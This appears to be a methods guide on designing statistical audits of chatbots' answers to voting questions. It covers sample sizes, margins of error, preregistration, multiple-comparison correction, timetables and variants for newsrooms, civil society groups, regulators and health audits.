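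Asking each of the four products 600 questions, once each, gives 2,400 answers. At an error rate of 15%, the margin of error for one product (half the width of its interval) is about 2.9 percentage points. If a product's true error rate is 15%, an audit of this size has about a 96% chance of showing that the rate is above 10%.

The audit is weaker at comparing products. Suppose two products have error rates of 10% and 15%, and on 15% of questions one is wrong and the other is right. The audit will detect the gap 70–90% of the time, depending on how many of the other pairs of products also differ. Guaranteeing at least an 80% chance of detection would take about 710 questions and another 125 hours of work, so the coalition accepts that the chance may be lower.

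The coalition also picks 100 of the questions at random and asks each product those questions two more times, for a total of 3,200 answers. Only the first run counts towards the error rate. The repeats show whether a typical error appears every time a question is asked or only sometimes. Using the 800 extra answers to cover 200 new questions would have cut the margin of error to 2.5 points, but the coalition would have lost that information and spent 100 hours writing the questions and reference answers, at 30 minutes each.

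At six minutes per answer, rating takes 320 hours, and rating a quarter of the answers a second time takes another 80. If 15% of answers are wrong, that quarter will include about 120 that the first rater marked wrong. This is enough to estimate, to within about 7 percentage points, how often a second rater agrees that an answer is wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues had a smaller share rated a second time, 300 of the 1,800 answers to ordinary voter questions.

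The 2.9-point margin applies if the questions are unrelated, which is roughly true if 20 regions have different rules. In a country with uniform rules, many of the 600 questions would be about the same fact. With 200 facts, three questions about each and a ρ of 0.2, the margin would be 3.4 points.

### The timetable

| Weeks | Stage | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Writing 600 questions and reference answers | 300 |
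| 5 | Pilot with 30 other questions, two runs each | 50 |
| 6 | Final changes and preregistration | – |
| 7–8 | Collection by hand, two minutes per answer | 107 |
| 9–11 | Blind rating by five people | 400 |
| 12–13 | Companies' replies | – |
| 14 | Publication, four weeks before the election | – |

The total is about 860 hours, not counting management and writing the report. At an assumed $40 an hour, that comes to about $34,000.

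The pilot shows how long rating takes, how often repeats disagree and which codes confuse the raters. The coalition decides in advance how to respond to the results. For example, if rating takes eight minutes per answer instead of six, the coalition will drop the repeats to keep rating at 400 hours.

Rules like this belong in the preregistered plan. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a template for recording the exact prompts, the model versions, the treatment of refusals and the history of the pilot, including how many wordings the researchers tried. To show why preregistration matters, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether a number in the prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on the model, the wording and other choices.

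Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because researchers can easily try many versions and report only one. This was a reply to some economists' objection that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The argument is convincing for an audit too, since the coalition could otherwise test several sets of questions and publish the one with the most errors. A dishonest auditor can still lie about the pilot, but a public, dated plan makes the lie riskier.

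Auditors should post their plan on a public registry. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a study of AI-written code, software blocked the experiment until the researchers had signed their plan, but outsiders can't verify the signature from the published files alone.

During collection, one person asks the questions in random order, from new accounts with memory off. Each question goes to all four apps within ten minutes, and the order of the apps is also random. In its first round, States United questioned Google's AI in September 2025 and ChatGPT in October, so the two products' error rates may have differed partly because of the dates.

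If a product visibly changes partway through, the coalition reports the two periods separately. A change after 240 questions would leave margins of error of 4.5 points for the first period and 3.7 for the second.

One rater judges all four first-run answers to a question, so that a strict rater affects every product equally. The rater does not see the product names. The companies then have ten days to contest the verdicts.

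If the coalition has to depart from its plan, it should list each departure. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what models leave out of medical answers, does this well. Its researchers planned to give every answer in the main run a structured evaluation and to check that method against doctors' ratings, but they evaluated only 245 of the 3,600 answers this way and never did the check. A table in the paper lists these changes, so readers can judge how much they weaken the results.

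### The decision rule

The coalition writes down before collection what it will need to see for each claim:

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| A product gives false answers to more than one in ten questions | Its whole 95% interval is above 10% |
| One product gives more false answers than another | The p-value is low enough after correction for six comparisons |
| Two products are about equally accurate | The whole 95% interval for the difference is within 5 points of zero |

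The coalition calls a comparison unresolved if the pair of products meets neither of the last two conditions. Without the condition for "about equally accurate", readers could easily mistake the lack of a significant difference for proof that two products are equal.

The coalition uses Holm's correction for the six comparisons, as Hagar did in the experiment on stored notes about users. The lowest p-value must be below 5% divided by six (0.83%), the next below 5% divided by five (1%), and so on. Testing stops at the first p-value that fails. This detects more real differences than the Bonferroni correction, which requires 0.83% for every pair.

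*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that a plan also state the limits of the claims. The coalition therefore writes in its plan that it will not estimate how many people lose their vote.

### A model results paragraph

The main results might read:

> From 7 to 18 September 2026, we put 600 questions about registering and voting to the free apps of four chatbots. Product A gave a false or outdated answer to 90 of them, or 15% (95% interval 12.4% to 18.1%). The rate was 14% for D (11.5% to 17.0%), 13% for C (10.5% to 15.9%) and 10% for B (7.8% to 12.7%). A, C and D give false or outdated answers to more than one in ten questions of this kind, but we can't say that of B. A's rate was 5.0 points higher than B's (1.9 to 8.1). We did not establish any other difference between products. Our questions came from calls to the election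 helpline, and chatbot users may ask different ones. We used new accounts and one language, and rated only the first reply. The companies may have changed their products since 18 September.

The correction changes the result for the 4-point gap between D and B. If D alone was wrong on 58 questions and B alone on 34, the p-value is 1.2%, which would be significant for a single comparison. But it is the second lowest of the six p-values, so it has to be below 1%, and the gap is not significant.

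An audit's results can be out of date by the time they are published. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), by 20 October, two weeks before the US midterms, ChatGPT had begun to draw directly on Democracy Works' data about registration, deadlines and polling places. An audit from September would describe ChatGPT without that data. If a company announces such a change before the audit is published, the coalition should say so beside the headline figure.

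### Versions for other auditors

| Auditor | Questions per product | Answers | Hours | Margin at a 15% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | 600 | 3,200 | 860 | ±2.9 points |
| Newsroom, two weeks | 100 | 400, plus reruns | 130 | ±7 points |
| Civil society group, monthly | 200 | 800 a month | 185 a month | ±5 points |
| Regulator with logs | 600 from logs, 600 as a test | 5,600 | Up to 2,000 | ±2.9 points |

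**A newsroom** with two weeks can spend four days writing questions, one on a short pilot and a one-page public plan, two collecting answers, three rating them and three on replies, then publish on the last day. It skips the random repeats. If it wants to print a wrong answer as an example, it asks that question ten more times so that it can tell readers how often the error occurs. These reruns must not count toward the error rate, because the reporters chose those questions for their wrong answers.

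The newsroom can say that a chatbot gave false answers to 15 of the 100 questions reporters asked it on certain dates. If the questions were drawn at random from a list, the newsroom can add that the rate for the whole list is probably between 9% and 23%. If reporters picked the questions, it should describe its statistical results as conditional on that set, as Luo and colleagues do for the 15 questions they chose from Google Trends.

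An audit of 100 questions usually can't rank the chatbots. If exactly one of two chatbots is wrong on 15 of the questions, those errors must split at least 13 to 2 for the difference to pass the first step of Holm's correction.

A civil society group that repeats the test every month can ask the same 100 questions each time, plus 100 new ones. It keeps the repeated questions unpublished and rechecks their reference answers before each round. If the verdict on a product's answer changes for ten of the repeated questions, the change in its error rate on those questions has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

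The group can write one plan for the whole year without knowing which models it will encounter. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its method in March 2026, along with a rule for which future models would qualify, and then tested six models released later. It treated the first as the real test of its hypothesis and the other five as exploratory. The group could similarly commit to testing whatever model each free app offers on the first Monday of the month, so that it can't quietly leave out a product that spoils the trend.

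With four products and 11 month-to-month changes each, a test at the 5% level will produce about two false alarms a year, so the group should check any sudden change with new questions before announcing it. It can then report that a product got better or worse on its questions, but it should not attribute the change to an update unless it has ruled out changes in the law, the web and the raters. Election offices could run this version themselves. De la Fuente and colleagues recommend that these offices regularly ask chatbots voters' questions and report errors to the companies.

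A regulator that can demand logs can use real questions instead of guessing what people ask. It draws 600 questions about voting at random from each company's logs, with the answers people received, and removes identifying details. Raters judge each answer by the voting rules in force on the day the user got it. The regulator should also check how the company picked out the questions about voting, because a filter that misses vague ones could make the chatbot look more accurate than it is.

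The regulator may then state what share of real answers were false, within the margin of error. If the logs contain 400,000 voting questions and the estimated error rate is 15%, users received about 60,000 false answers, with an interval from 49,000 to 72,000. The regulator may not claim that those users were misled, because some will have checked or ignored the answer.

The rates from logs are also a poor basis for comparing companies, because their users may ask questions of different difficulty. To compare them, the regulator takes 150 questions from each company's logs and asks every product all 600, following the coalition's protocol. It can also check whether a company's answers to test accounts are better than those in its logs.

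The European Commission says OpenAI's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act must cover elections and users' physical and mental well-being. A regulator that has independently measured the chatbot's error rate could check whether that assessment is realistic.

### What a health audit would change

The main outcome should be whether an answer is safe to act on, with accuracy secondary, as in *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*. Unsafe answers are rarer than wrong ones, and smaller differences in their rate matter, so the audit needs many questions. Detecting a difference between 5% and 7% unsafe answers takes about 1,560 questions, if one product's answer is unsafe and the other's is safe on 8% of them.

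*A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* asked five chatbots only 61 questions about a common vaginal infection. It found unsafe or potentially misleading content from all five but no significant overall difference in safety. The paper rightly warns that the lack of a significant difference does not show that the chatbots are equally safe.

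The auditor should make emergencies a larger share of the test than they are of real questions, then weight the results to correct for the difference. With 150 different emergencies, an under-triage rate of 15% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

Two doctors should rate every answer, because rating medical advice takes more judgement than checking a deadline. This raises the rating time from 400 hours to 640, paid at a doctor's hourly rate. The reference answers should allow a range of acceptable advice, and the auditor should count answers that would send someone to hospital needlessly as well as those that miss an emergency. The protocol also needs scripted replies for when a chatbot asks about age or symptoms.

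An audit should code omissions separately for potential harm. In *IatroBench*, the harm from omissions differed significantly between questions in a lay person's words and the same questions from a physician for three of five models. An audit that uses only clinically worded questions could therefore misjudge the answers patients get.

Patients should help write the questions and judge whether the answers are clear. In their checklist, Huo and colleagues ask researchers to report any such involvement, ethics approval, and how they protected patients' data. A health auditor who takes questions from real patients' messages should settle ethics approval and data protection before the pilot.
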